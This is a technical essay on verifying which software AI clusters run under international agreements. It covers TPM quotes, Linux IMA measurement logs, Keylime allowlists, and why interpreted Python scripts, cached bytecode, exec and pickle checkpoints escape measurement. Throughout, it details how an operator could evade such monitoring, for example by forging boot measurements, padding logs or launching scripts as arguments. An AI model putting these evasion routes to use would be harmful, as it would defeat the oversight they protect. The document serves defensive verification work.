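# Measuring Python scripts, container images and run-time compiled GPU kernels in AI jobs

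## What a verifier learns from a hash of an AI job's software

The *operator* of a cluster of AI chips, the organisation that owns and runs the machines, declares that the cluster is serving a model to users. A *verifier*, an outside party that checks such claims, perhaps a regulator or a rival government, wants evidence of which software the machines ran. The usual evidence is a signed list of hashes, short fingerprints that each machine computes of its own programs as it loads them. In computer security, to *measure* software or data is to hash it and record the hash where later software cannot erase it. In *remote attestation*, a machine sends signed measurements to the verifier, which judges them.

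Remote attestation is older than the interest in AI. In *Trusted Platform Module Evolution*, Osborn and Challener (2013) describe a company network that admits a laptop only after the laptop has proved that nobody modified its software. A similar question arises for AI in work on possible treaties. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) ask how states could check rules on AI work that occupies thousands of chips for months. They argue that, for most such rules, much of the difficulty is finding out which models, data and code the operator used, so that somebody can test them. Two of their subgoals are to confirm that a declared workload is what the operator claims and that a known data centre does nothing undeclared. A serving cluster that trains an undeclared model at night would fail the second check.

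### Hashes and reference values

A hash function turns a file of any length into a value of fixed length, which is 32 bytes for the common function SHA-256. The same file always gives the same value. Changing one character changes the value completely, and nobody has a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 value. This protection can weaken over time. SHA-1, an older function that early security chips relied on, was designed to make an attacker need at least 2^80 attempts to find two such files, but Osborn and Challener put the figure at about 2^61.5 by 2013.

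A verifier can use a file's hash to check whether the file is identical to one whose hash it already holds, called a *reference value*. Without a reference value, the hash of a file the verifier has never seen is close to useless. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's general model of attestation, expect reference values to come typically from a manufacturer. That works for firmware, or for the Linux kernel of a well-known distribution, because the vendor ships the same bytes to thousands of customers. But no vendor publishes the hash of a training script that the operator's own staff edited this morning. The hash of such a file means little unless the verifier has the file itself or the word of a reviewer who has read it.

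A hash can also serve as a commitment. The operator hands over the hash now and keeps the file, which the verifier may demand later. The operator cannot then substitute a different file. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that uses such commitments for the network traffic entering and leaving a data centre. The verifier stores only hashes and asks for the data behind a random sample of them. If a fraction p of the records is false, k random challenges catch at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. At a misreporting rate of 0.1%, 3,200 challenges therefore have a 96% chance of catching one, however many records there are. Sampling works less well for code than for traffic, because one altered file among 10,000 can change what a whole job computes, and a random sample of 3,200 files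 would miss it about two times in three.

### The TPM, its registers and the quote

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip that keeps a machine's measurements outside ordinary memory, because whoever controls that memory can rewrite what it holds. According to Osborn and Challener, the TPM's designers wanted it to add no more than a dollar to the price of a PC, so they made it passive. It answers commands and never inspects the machine on its own.

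The record sits in *Platform Configuration Registers* (PCRs), normally 24 of them. No command sets a PCR to a chosen value. Software can only *extend* it, and the TPM then computes

new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings of bytes. Say a register starts at zero, the firmware sends the hash *a* of the bootloader, and the bootloader sends the hash *b* of the Linux kernel. The register then holds H(H(0 ‖ *a*) ‖ *b*). An operator who wants to hide *a* after the fact would have to find some further value that brings the register to what an innocent boot would have produced, which amounts to running the hash function backwards. Only a reboot clears the register.

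The verifier can't read individual measurements from the final value, so the firmware and the operating system also keep an ordinary log of what they measured, in order. The verifier runs the log through the extend rule. If the result matches the value in the register, nobody has edited the log since the machine wrote it, and the verifier can compare each entry with its reference value.

In *measured boot*, each start-up stage hashes the next one and extends a PCR with the hash before handing over control, so a tampered bootloader's hash is recorded before it runs. The firmware uses PCRs 0 to 7, which TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II* describes individually. According to the UAPI Group's *Linux TPM PCR Registry*, GRUB, a common Linux bootloader, then records its commands and the kernel command line in PCR 8, and every file it reads, including the kernel image, in PCR 9.

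Unlike measured boot, Secure Boot has the firmware check a signature on the bootloader and refuse to start an unsigned one. *Attestation Security*, part of the documentation for the open-source attestation service Keylime, describes how an attacker can get around this check by installing an old bootloader with a known flaw, which the firmware accepts because the vendor's signature is still valid. A verifier who holds reference values only for current bootloaders would notice the old one, because its hash would match none of them.

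The *quote* carries the result to the verifier. The verifier sends a nonce, which is a fresh random number, and the TPM signs the nonce together with a digest of the chosen PCRs, using a key that only the TPM holds. The nonce stops the operator from replaying an old quote. According to the tutorial *TPM2 Quote*, the signed structure in the current TPM generation also contains counts of resets and restarts, so a verifier with two quotes can tell whether the machine rebooted between them. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the nonce shows only that the TPM signed after the verifier asked, not how long before that the measurements were made. For example, a machine that booted in March will return a fresh quote in June that describes the software measured in March.

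### Boot time, load time and run time

When software is measured therefore matters as much as the signature. *Boot-time measurement* happens while the machine starts. *Load-time measurement* hashes a file when a program opens it or maps it into memory. The Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), part of the Linux kernel, does this and extends register 10. *Run-time measurement* happens while the program is executing, and it would have to cover whatever the program builds in memory.

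A server in an AI cluster might boot once a quarter and run hundreds of jobs between boots. The boot-time measurements are the same for all of those jobs, so a verifier cannot use them to tell whether a job serves a model or trains one.

Newer hardware mostly adds more boot-time evidence. In confidential computing, a processor feature such as Intel's TDX runs a virtual machine in encrypted memory that the host's software cannot read. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a remote party receives a signed measurement of the software that the virtual machine launched with and a report from the GPU. *PAL*M* (2026) lists the GPU's boot ROM, its firmware and whether it is in confidential mode as examples of what the GPU reports. All of these are settled before a job starts.

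### An operator who may wish to mislead

Most attestation systems protect the operator from someone else. Keylime assumes an attacker who controls the network and all the files and memory of the attested machine, but cannot tamper with the parts that measurement relies on, which are the firmware, the measuring code in the Linux kernel, the TPM and the small management computer on the server's board that loads the firmware. This model suits a company worried about intruders. The verifier of an AI agreement has to guard against the operator, who owns the server, can physically alter it, chooses its firmware and employs its administrators.

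The TPM does not check who sends it a measurement, so anyone who controls the first code to run at power-on can send the expected hashes and then boot something else. For this reason, Osborn and Challener say that the first code should be completely write-protected. That protection would probably be hard for an intruder to defeat over the network, but I would not expect it to be hard for an owner with physical access to the board.

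 The owner has time and physical access, and nobody on site to stop the attempt.

A quote also identifies a TPM but not the machine that contains it. According to Keylime, the manufacturer's certificate for the chip contains nothing about that machine. An operator could have a server running the expected software answer the verifier's challenges for one that isn't, unless the verifier has tied each chip to a particular machine, by inspection or through a device certificate from the server's maker. The problem is worse for virtual machines, because their TPM is often software that the cloud provider runs, and the provider may be the party under inspection.

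An operator can also pad the log with the hash of an approved serving program that never ran, because any program that can reach the TPM can extend a register. An approved entry in a log is therefore fairly weak evidence that the program ran. The absence of unapproved entries is stronger evidence that nothing unapproved ran, because the extend rule prevents operators from removing a hash, provided that the machine measures everything that could matter.

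Encrypted virtual machines do not solve this problem. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that their makers designed them to withstand software attacks and have recently given up resistance to physical attack to make them faster. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) notes that their attestation reports contain no evidence that the hosting site prevents tampering, and it proposes that the cloud provider add a signed TPM quote to show that the machine is in the provider's own data centre. This helps a customer who trusts the provider, but if the provider is also the operator, the verifier has to trust the operator's signature, which it was hoping to avoid.

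The hardware itself has a mixed security record. Baker and colleagues note that a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's TPM in 2020 despite its high security certification, and that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 across its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. They suggest physical monitoring, such as tamper-evident cameras, to compensate for some of these weaknesses. Cankaya and colleagues avoid the problem by placing their hashing devices on the cables, in a design that doesn't require both sides to trust the same processor.

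Even if the verifier can trust the hardware, a TPM that never received a training script's hash cannot help verify the script. Baker and colleagues list as an open problem how to verify a workload's code when the verifier can already check the system software beneath it. The answer depends on what an AI job consists of.

### The parts of an AI job

One example is a training job, which a cluster declared as serving should not contain. The operator starts one container image, a packaged set of files holding a program and nearly everything it depends on, with the command `python train.py --config run.yaml`. The script uses PyTorch, the most common library for building neural networks, and turns on torch.compile, a PyTorch feature that turns a model's Python code into faster GPU code during the job. One operation in the model has its own GPU kernel, a function that runs on the GPU. The operator's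 engineers wrote it in Triton, a language and compiler for GPU kernels that is unrelated to NVIDIA's serving software of the same name. The dataset is stored outside the image, and the job ends by writing a checkpoint, a file of trained model weights.

From the bottom of the machine to the top, the example job has these parts:

| Layer | In the example job | How it reaches the machine |
|---|---|---|
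| Firmware | Start-up code of the mainboard and of the GPUs | Stored in chips on the boards |
| Linux kernel | One build of Linux and its start-up options | The bootloader reads it from the server's disk |
| GPU driver | NVIDIA's driver: a module inside the Linux kernel, plus libraries | On the server's disk; the container borrows the libraries |
| Container runtime | The program that unpacks the image and starts its processes apart from the rest of the system | On the server's disk |
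| Container image | One image | Usually downloaded from a registry, a server that stores images |
| Python interpreter | The program `python` | Machine code in the image |
| Libraries | PyTorch, Triton and their dependencies | In the image, partly machine code and partly Python text |
| Scripts | `train.py` and the source of the custom GPU kernel | Python text in the image |
| Configuration | `run.yaml`, the command line, environment variables | `run.yaml` is in the image; the rest arrives at launch |
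| Data | The training dataset | Mounted from storage outside the image |
| GPU kernels | Ready-made ones from the libraries, those that torch.compile generates, and the custom Triton one | The ready-made ones are in library files; the job compiles the others |
| Output | The checkpoint | The job writes it at the end |

When the operator types the command, the container runtime unpacks the image and starts the interpreter, which reads `train.py` as text and executes it. The script imports the libraries, reads settings such as the model size and the number of training steps from `run.yaml`, and starts drawing batches from the dataset. When the model first runs, torch.compile translates its Python code into GPU kernels, and the Triton compiler builds the custom kernel at about the same point. These generated kernels do much of the arithmetic for the rest of the job, but on a server that has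 never run the job before, none of them exists as a file or in memory at launch.

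## How Linux measures files as they are loaded

Measured boot stops at the Linux kernel. In the example training job, the running system opens the Python interpreter, PyTorch's libraries and `train.py` later, so the boot-time registers don't cover them. The Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) measures files like these. It began as a project at IBM's research laboratory, and *Design and Implementation of a TCG-based Integrity Measurement Architecture* (Sailer, Zhang and colleagues, 2004) describes the first version. The goal was to let a remote party learn which software a Linux machine had loaded, from the firmware up to the applications, with no special hardware beyond a TPM.

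The boot procedure could not be reused for a running system. Boot loads a few components in a fixed order, so a healthy machine ends up with the same register values every time. A running system loads programs in an order that depends on timing and on what its users do, and this order will almost never be the same on two healthy machines. Sailer and colleagues therefore had the Linux kernel keep an ordered list of measurements in its own memory, and used the TPM register only to protect that list against later editing.

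Sailer and colleagues also chose to hash files at the moment of use because the alternatives had weaknesses. An earlier system, Terra, hashed a virtual machine's disk block by block. That produced about 20 MB of hashes for a 4 GB partition, and it was hard to tell from a changed block which program had changed. Checking the important files on disk at intervals can miss what a program loads, because the people who run the machine can make the program load some other file, for instance through a command-line option or a link. Sailer and colleagues did not assume that these people were trustworthy, so their assumptions are closer to those of an AI agreement than those behind most later uses of IMA. They did assume there would be no physical attacks on the machine.

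### The events that trigger a measurement

A *hook* is a place in the Linux kernel's code where it calls an extra function before it carries on. IMA uses hooks at the points where software enters memory. Four of them matter most for an AI job:

| Event | Name in IMA's rules | In the example job |
|---|---|---|
| A process starts a program | BPRM_CHECK | The container runtime starts `python` |
| A process maps a file into memory as executable code | FILE_MMAP | The interpreter loads PyTorch's compiled libraries |
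| A process opens a file, for example to read it | FILE_CHECK | The script opens `run.yaml` |
| The Linux kernel loads a module, an extension to itself | MODULE_CHECK | The server loads NVIDIA's driver |

When the container runtime starts `python`, the Linux kernel opens the program file and the first hook passes it to IMA. If the rules select the file, IMA hashes its full contents, adds a line to the list and extends PCR 10 before the program starts to run. The dynamic loader, a small helper, then maps the shared libraries that `python` needs, and the second hook passes each one to IMA. When the script imports PyTorch, Python loads PyTorch's compiled parts in the same way, which adds more lines to the list. IMA therefore records the hash of any code loaded this way in PCR 10 before that code can run and interfere.

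Files that a program only reads are harder to classify, because no flag distinguishes a configuration file from a photograph or from a Python script that an interpreter will run. IMA can hash every file that certain users open, but then the measurement list fills up with data files.

A file might also change between hashing and use. The Linux kernel blocks writes to a file while an executable mapping of it exists, but not during ordinary reads. The 2004 prototype therefore watched for a process that opened a measured file for writing while another process was still reading it. When that happened, the prototype extended the register with a random number and discarded the number, so no list could match the register and the machine failed every attestation until it rebooted. The prototype did the same when someone with administrator rights wrote directly to the disk or to the kernel's memory,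 and when the measuring code hit an error.

This rule is sensible against a hostile operator, who can't get a clean record by breaking the measuring code. But it doesn't show what happened. The operator can blame a fault, and the verifier has lost its evidence about that server from the last good quote onwards. An agreement would need to say how many such failures are tolerable.

### The policy decides what goes into the log

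IMA measures only what its *policy* selects. A policy is a list of rules, each with an action such as `measure` or `dont_measure`, an event, and conditions such as the user or file system type. IMA checks the rules in order, and the first matching `measure` or `dont_measure` rule determines whether it takes a measurement.

*Runtime Integrity Monitoring*, a documentation page for the attestation service Keylime, gives an example policy. The policy first excludes nine types of file system, then logs, audit records and temporary files. Three `measure` rules follow, for every program that starts, every file that a process maps as executable, and every module that the administrator account (root) loads. No rule covers ordinary reads, so the log would have no entry for `run.yaml`. The excluded file systems include overlayfs, which container runtimes commonly use, so on a server with this policy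 the example job's whole image could go unrecorded.

A log without unapproved entries is therefore useful evidence only if the policy covers the relevant files. The operator normally writes the policy, so the verifier also needs evidence of which policy was in use. GRUB records the Linux kernel's command line in PCR 8, and the options on it show whether the operator picked one of IMA's built-in policies. For a custom policy file, IMA has another hook that can measure the file as the Linux kernel loads it.

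### A line of the log

Keylime prints the first lines of a real log. Shortened, one of them looks like this:

`10 3d1452eb… ima-ng sha1:a212d835… /usr/lib/systemd/systemd`

The first field, 10, is the number of the register. The third, `ima-ng`, is the name of the template, which is the layout of the line. The fourth is the hash of the file's contents, with the name of the hash function in front. The last is the path under which a process opened the file, which is labelled only a hint in the log's column heading. The second field is the *template hash*, which IMA computes over the file's hash and path together and adds to PCR 10. In the 2004 prototype, the register covered only the files' contents, so an operator could have changed the file names in the list without detection. With the current template, changing a name would also change the template hash.

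The first line of every log is named `boot_aggregate` and contains a hash over the boot-time registers, which ties the list of files to the record of the boot that preceded it.

Keylime's sample log still uses SHA-1 for file contents, although the documentation expects SHA-256 on more recent systems. The choice of hash matters more for checking an agreement than for catching intruders. An intruder would have to match the hash of a file that somebody else wrote, and nobody has a practical way to do that even for SHA-1. But an operator writes its own files, so it could exploit SHA-1's weakness to prepare a harmless program and a forbidden one with the same hash, then show the verifier only the harmless one. A verifier would therefore want SHA-256 in the fourth field. The Linux kernel always uses SHA-1 for the second field, but recent versions also extend the TPM's SHA-256 registers with a SHA-256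 template hash. The verifier can recompute that hash from the rest of the line.

### Two files in the chain

Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so take a toy rule in which the measurements and the register are three-digit numbers:

new value = last three digits of (7 × old value + measurement)

Suppose the register holds 412 after the `boot_aggregate` line. The container runtime starts `python`, whose template hash is 305. The TPM computes 7 × 412 + 305 = 3,189 and keeps the last three digits, 189. Python then loads a PyTorch library whose template hash is 760, and the TPM computes 7 × 189 + 760 = 2,083 and keeps 083. The verifier receives a quote containing 083.

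The operator also sends the log, and the verifier redoes the sums. With both lines in place, it gets 083, which matches the quote, so it accepts the log as the one the machine wrote. If the operator deletes the `python` line, the verifier calculates 7 × 412 + 760 = 3,644 and keeps 644, which doesn't match the quote and so reveals the deletion. Swapping the two lines gives 813. PCR 10 has no reference value because two servers that loaded the same two files in different orders end at 083 and 813, even though nothing is wrong with either server, so the verifier has to read the log.

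The toy rule is insecure because an operator who deletes the `python` line can work out by hand that an invented line with the measurement 575 brings 644 back to 083. Under SHA-256, nobody has a practical way to find such a number, and the number would also have to be the template hash of some file hash and path.

### Checking a machine from outside

The verifier checks an IMA log the same way as a boot log, by asking for a fresh quote and replaying the log against it. Sailer and colleagues described this exchange in 2004, and it has hardly changed since. The machine collects the log after the quote, so a busy server may send a few more entries than the quote covers. The verifier can leave those for the next round.

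*TPM-Attest* (2026), a proposal to use attestation against cheating in computer games, includes a small trial of this step on one desktop PC. The verifying server rejected all 100 reports with a shortened IMA log and all 100 with duplicated lines. The arithmetic predicts this result, so the trial shows only that one implementation calculated correctly. It did not include an attacker with control of the Linux kernel.

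One check is not enough for a job that runs for weeks. Sailer and colleagues point out that a machine could pass a check, run something else, reboot into the approved state and pass again. To detect this, they required the later log to begin with an exact copy of the earlier one, and they added a counter to the list that goes up with every reboot. The reset counts in a current TPM quote serve the same purpose as that counter. A verifier that checks a training server every hour can therefore follow one growing log through the whole run, and a gap in the log means a reboot that the operator has to explain.

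These measurements depend on the Linux kernel, which does the hashing. The verifier uses evidence from measured boot to accept only Linux kernels that it knows contain the measuring code. But an accepted Linux kernel can still have a flaw that an attacker exploits after boot. *PDRIMA* (2025), which proposes a similar scheme for the protected part of ARM processors, notes that IMA and the systems that extend it all share this weakness. Measurements already in the register survive such an attack, but software loaded afterwards may go unmeasured. Sailer and colleagues also left out attacks in which devices overwrite the Linux kernel's code by writing directly to memory. GPUs and network cards in an AI server routinely write directly to memory, so the verifier would need to know that the hardware limits on such access are switched on.

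### How many files, and at what cost

In 2004 it was unclear whether a full list of loaded software would be short enough to use. Sailer and colleagues used the example of an online bookstore's server running the Apache web server and the Tomcat application server on Red Hat Linux 9. They reported about 250 entries for a typical web server and 500 to 600 for a desktop machine after a week.

To test whether the list would expose an attack, they installed a *rootkit*, a set of programs that hides an intruder, on a clean machine. Line 110 of the list held the hash of `syslogd`, the program that writes the system's logs. After the attack, a second `syslogd` entry with a different hash appeared at line 525, because the rootkit had replaced the program with its own version.

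On a desktop with a 2.4 GHz Pentium processor, mapping a tiny file took 1.65 microseconds without IMA. IMA added 0.08 microseconds if it had already measured the file, as it had for more than 99.9% of requests. A new file took about 5.4 milliseconds, almost all of it spent waiting for the TPM, so the web server's 250 files would take less than 1.5 seconds in total. Hashing ran at about 80 MB per second. At that speed, a 1 GB GPU library would delay the start of a job by about 13 seconds, though current processors hash many times faster.

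Mosayyebzadeh, Mohan and colleagues (2019), in *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud*, tested a heavier load by compiling the Linux kernel, a job that starts many programs and reads many files. They ran the compilation as root, with a policy that made IMA measure every program and every file read by root. They found no noticeable slowdown at any number of threads. The result is a little less certain because their servers had no hardware TPM, so they imitated its delay with figures from another machine, and because they plotted the times on a logarithmic scale, which would hide a difference of a few percent.

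Even a slowdown of a few percent would matter little to a training job, which opens its programs and libraries in the first minutes and then runs from memory for days. I/O-heavy compilation is close to the worst case, so the slowdown is probably not a serious argument against IMA on an AI cluster.

### Measuring and refusing

Measurement lets every file run and leaves someone else to judge the files. IMA can also *appraise* files, in which case the Linux kernel checks each one against an expected hash or signature stored with it and refuses to open the file if the check fails. The prototype's designers had already sketched such a mode, in which the machine starts with a set of approved hashes and stops any other program from loading. They added that the remote party would still have to do its own checking, because its requirements might differ from those of the machine's owner.

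The two functions share hooks and policy language. A rule in Keylime's instructions requires a signature on every program that belongs to root, and a boot option sets how strictly the machine applies it. In "fix" mode, unsigned programs still run, and the log only gains an extra field with the signature where one exists. In enforcement mode, the machine blocks unsigned programs.

Enforcement helps a company keep intruders' programs off its servers. It helps a verifier less, because the operator normally holds the signing key and can sign anything. Since version 5.6, Linux can also measure the keys it accepts for checking signatures, so a verifier can tell from the log whose key is in use. If that key belonged to the verifier and the boot-time measurements showed that enforcement was on, software without the verifier's signature could not start through IMA's hooks, and the verifier would not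 have to detect it afterwards. But the verifier could then block any program on the cluster, including urgent security fixes, and few operators would accept that outside a very strict agreement.

### Measured once

Of the limits that IMA's maintainers described in February 2025, the most important for an AI job is that IMA normally measures a file only once. It keeps a record of the files it has hashed and adds another line for a file only if its contents change or the machine reboots. Keylime's instructions include a demonstration in which the user signs a copy of a small program and runs it, which adds one line to the log. The user then appends a single byte and runs the program again, which adds a second line with a different hash. Running the program again without changing it would not have added a line.

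The log therefore records only first uses, without times or counts. A program that ran once in March and one that has run every night since March each have one line, and a verifier that polls every hour can determine only the hour in which the line first appeared. Once a machine has run the faulty version of a program, going back to that version after a security update would add nothing to the log. The maintainers acknowledged that they still need a good way to detect this. They had discussed letting measurements expire after a set time, but nobody had submitted the code, and they invited others to write it.

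On a cluster declared as serving, `python` and the PyTorch libraries are already in the log, so a training job that later starts with the same interpreter and libraries adds no new lines for them. The two jobs differ mostly in their scripts and configuration. A verifier could partly address this by requiring a reboot before each declared job, so that each log starts empty. On the test servers of Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues, the firmware took about 4 minutes to start, or 40 seconds with a slimmer open-source replacement. Servers full of GPUs may well take longer, but the delay is small for a job that runs for a month. It would matter much more on a cluster that starts hundreds of short jobs a day.

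A second limit is that IMA does not guarantee file paths, as its maintainers have said. IMA identifies a file by its record in the file system. A file moved within the same file system keeps that record, so the move adds no new line to the log. An earlier proposal to protect directories had stalled. The maintainers think that the contents a process reads can corrupt it, and that where those contents came from is irrelevant. This is reasonable, so the verifier should judge a line by its hash and give little weight to its path.

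The third limit is that measurement policies usually leave out file systems that exist only in memory. This is reasonable for `/proc` and `/sys`, whose files expose the Linux kernel's own state and where no user can put a program of their choice. But tmpfs, a general-purpose file system in memory, accepts any file. The maintainers defended its exclusion by arguing that it is empty at boot and filled by the running system, which makes its contents a question of run-time integrity. A company that trusts its own administrators can accept this exclusion, but the verifier of an AI agreement should ask for a policy without it, even if the log becomes longer, because the administrators work for the operator.

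AI clusters often keep their Python environments on network storage, where files are harder to measure reliably. In the 2004 prototype, the Linux kernel could not detect whether another machine had changed a remote file, so it hashed the file again at each use. Sailer and colleagues considered these measurements unreliable unless the machine first made a protected local copy of the whole file. Copying the environment to each server's own disk before launch would avoid the problem.

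### Keylime and its allowlist

Each server's log has to be checked for as long as the server runs, and Keylime does this. According to *Trusting the Cloud-Native Edge* (2024), Keylime began at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and is now an open-source project of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation. A small program called the agent runs on each monitored machine. A registrar keeps the identities of the TPMs, and a central verifier holds the reference values and does the checking. An administrator controls these components with a command-line tool.

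*Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023) describes one round of attestation. The central program sends the agent a list of registers, and the agent returns the quote with the boot log and the IMA log. The central program then checks both logs against its policy. It repeats this at short intervals. When Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues ran an unlisted script on a server, Keylime detected it in under a second, and after about three seconds the other servers had cut their encrypted connections to that machine.

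The reference values for files form an *allowlist*, which pairs each path with one or more acceptable hashes. A separate list contains patterns for paths the check should ignore. A single unknown file makes the check fail. In the sample output in Keylime's documentation, 781 entries are good and one is missing from the allowlist, so the central program marks the machine as failed and stops polling it. The ignore patterns deserve as much attention as the hashes, because a file whose path matches one can have any contents and still pass.

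Keylime supplies a script that creates an allowlist by hashing the files on a running system, and a tool that can build a policy from an existing IMA log. The documentation calls them a starting point and advises administrators to build the list on a machine with no network connection. Both approaches assume that the existing machine is good. This is reasonable for an administrator who installed the machine. But if an operator builds the list for an outside verifier, every program already on that machine is approved, whatever it does.

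Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues faced the same question in cloud computing. They concluded that a cloud provider could check a customer's firmware but would struggle to check the running software, because only the customer knows which programs it intends to run. In an AI agreement, the verifier needs this knowledge, which the operator has.

### Updates and false alarms

Even a good allowlist goes out of date. *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (Ozga, Le Quoc and Fetzer, 2021) describes how an ordinary security update replaces some libraries, the new hashes appear in the log, and the monitoring system reports an attack. The verifier cannot distinguish a repaired library from a sabotaged one using the log alone. Adding the new hashes in advance is difficult because packages depend on each other, the final configuration can depend on the order of installation,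 and security fixes arrive without warning.

Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-TLS*, summarise a 2025 case study of Keylime by Ruffin and colleagues. The study found that unexpected operating system updates made healthy machines fail attestation, and it identified five weaknesses that let an attacker escape detection by IMA. Replacing the fixed list with policies that software generates dynamically mitigated these problems, but the checking still depended on constant online monitoring. The summary supports the claim that updates break fixed allowlists, but it gives no rate of false alarms before or after the change, so a verifier cannot use it to estimate how many alarms to expect from a cluster of a given size.

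Alternatively, if the maker of each package signs its files and the log includes the signatures, the verifier needs one certificate per maker instead of a list of hashes. Ozga and colleagues name two obstacles. Linux distributions would have to change how they build packages, which their communities had not agreed to do, and packages also contain installation scripts that alter system settings in ways that a file signature does not cover. Their solution is an intermediate server that fetches packages, rewrites the unsafe scripts, signs the files and passes the result on. It handled 99.76% of the packages in the two main collections of Alpine Linux, a small distribution, and made the collections 3.6% larger.

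Keylime warns that a signature check still passes if someone renames a signed file or replaces it with an older signed version, just as the old bootloaders still pass Secure Boot. An allowlist of hashes avoids this weakness as long as someone removes the old hashes.

A combination of these methods looks workable for the operating system of a GPU server. The operator could announce each update before installing it, and the verifier could fetch the same packages from the distribution, hash them and add the hashes to its list. These methods do not help with the operator's own software, which may change many times a day.

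## When the program is a script read by an interpreter

The operator's staff write mostly Python for the example job: `train.py`, the modules it imports and the source of the custom GPU kernel. These files determine whether the job trains a model or serves one. IMA records them less reliably than it records compiled programs, although they are ordinary files on the same disk.

A processor executes instructions only from memory that the Linux kernel has marked as executable. To run a compiled library, a process has to ask the kernel to map the file as executable, and IMA's hook catches that request. A Python script doesn't need to be mapped this way, because the interpreter reads `train.py` into ordinary memory, translates it into *bytecode*, a compact list of instructions for the interpreter, and works through the list. The processor executes only compiled code, mainly the interpreter, which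 IMA has already hashed.

The Python process opens its script and modules with the same kind of request it uses for `run.yaml` and the dataset. Whether a file is program or data therefore depends on what the interpreter later does with the bytes in its own memory. Sailer and colleagues described this problem for the bash shell in 2004.

Program and data are hard to separate even inside the interpreter. In some training frameworks, a line in `run.yaml` such as `optimizer: torch.optim.AdamW` names a function, which the script then looks up and calls. Sailer and colleagues proposed deciding whether to measure an input by whether the verifier could interpret its hash. A configuration file can have known good contents, so they would measure it like a program, but nobody can predict the right requests from a web server's customers. A training dataset has one correct hash if the operator freezes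 it before the run, but a stream of newly collected text has none.

### One script, launched in two ways

An operator can launch a script directly with `./train.py` if the file has execute permission and its first line names an interpreter, such as `#!/usr/bin/python3`. The Linux kernel opens `train.py` as the program to start, reads the first line and then starts Python. IMA's hook for starting programs runs for both files, so the log gets one line for `train.py` and one for `python3`.

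With `python train.py`, the Linux kernel starts only Python. The kernel passes the script's name to Python as an argument without interpreting it, and Python later opens the file as an ordinary read. Under a policy like the example in Keylime's documentation, which has no rule for ordinary reads, the log gains one line, for the interpreter. Nicholas Wang, a University of Illinois researcher who was testing Keylime, raised this with IMA's maintainers in February 2025 and called the difference between the two results drastic.

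AI jobs mostly use the second form. PyTorch's standard launcher for jobs on several GPUs, `torchrun`, starts one Python process per GPU and passes the script to each as an argument. If a serving cluster's log already lists the interpreter and libraries, a training job launched this way might add no new lines to it.

This affects proposals that build on IMA, such as *Attestable Audit* (2026), which describes a way for a vendor to keep a script private. A certificate about the script's properties replaces the reference value, and the verifier matches the certificate to the running script through the hash that IMA recorded. This would suit an AI agreement, since operators won't want to hand over their training code. But the method requires a log entry for the script, which exists only if the operator launched the script directly or the IMA policy covers reads. Even then, a direct launch would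 record only the main file. In a typical training job, `train.py` is short, and the model and the training loop are in modules that it imports.

### The routes by which program text reaches Python

The table compares two policies. The narrow policy measures programs that start and files that processes map as executable. The broad policy also measures every file that a process opens for reading. Both columns are for policies that don't exclude the file system or user account concerned.

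| Program text | Is there a file to hash? | Narrow policy | Broad policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main script, launched directly | Yes | Recorded | Recorded |
| Main script, passed as an argument | Yes | Missed | Recorded |
| Imported module, read as source | Yes | Missed | Recorded |
| Imported module, read as cached bytecode | Yes, the cache file | Missed | Only the cache file recorded |
| Text on the command line (`python -c`) | No | Missed | Missed |
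| Text through standard input | Only if the input comes from a file | Missed | The file, where there is one |
| Text that a running program builds in memory | No | Missed | Missed |
| Checkpoint in the pickle format | Yes | Missed | Recorded, as one large file |

After Python first translates a module into bytecode, it normally saves the bytecode in a `.pyc` file so that the next start is faster. On later imports, Python by default compares the source file's size and modification time with those stored in the cache file. If they match, it runs the cached bytecode without opening the source. A log under the broad policy then contains the hash of the cache file, which the verifier cannot compare with the source it reviewed. The same source can also produce cache files with different hashes on two servers, because each cache file includes the source's modification time. An operator can avoid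 both problems by supplying an image without cache files on a read-only file system, so that Python has to translate the source at every start. Jobs then start more slowly, which hardly matters if they run for weeks.

Text passed on the command line exists only in the process's memory. Text that arrives through standard input, the channel for typed or piped text, may or may not come from a file. Notebooks, which researchers use to run code piece by piece, send each piece to a running Python process as a message, so the code Python ran may not be in any file on disk.

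Python programs also build code while they run. The built-in function `exec` runs a string as Python code. Python's standard `dataclasses` module writes small functions as text and executes them this way, and parts of PyTorch do the same with whole models, so banning `exec` would break the example job. torch.compile also generates GPU code from Python, which raises separate problems.

Many checkpoints contain instructions as well as data. *Pickle* is Python's format for saving objects to a file, and PyTorch has long used it for checkpoints. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and these instructions can call any function that the Python process can import, with arguments given in the file. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has by default loaded checkpoints in a restricted mode that permits only an approved list of functions. A script can switch the restriction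 off, so the verifier would have to know the script as well as the PyTorch version. The safetensors format is safer because it contains only a short header and raw numbers, and no instructions. An agreement could require it with little burden on the operator.

### Hashing every file that the job reads

The broad policy needs no new software. Wang suspected that it would be unmanageable and unbearably slow, but gave no measurements. Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues measured such a policy in the compilation test and found no noticeable slowdown.

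That test doesn't apply to AI jobs, because compilation reads many small source files, whereas a training job may read terabytes. IMA hashes the whole file when a process opens it, even if the process needs only a small part. If one processor core hashes 2 GB per second, a 10 TB dataset takes about 83 minutes to hash, and every server that opens all the files must repeat the work. A checkpoint for a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, is 140 GB and takes 70 seconds.

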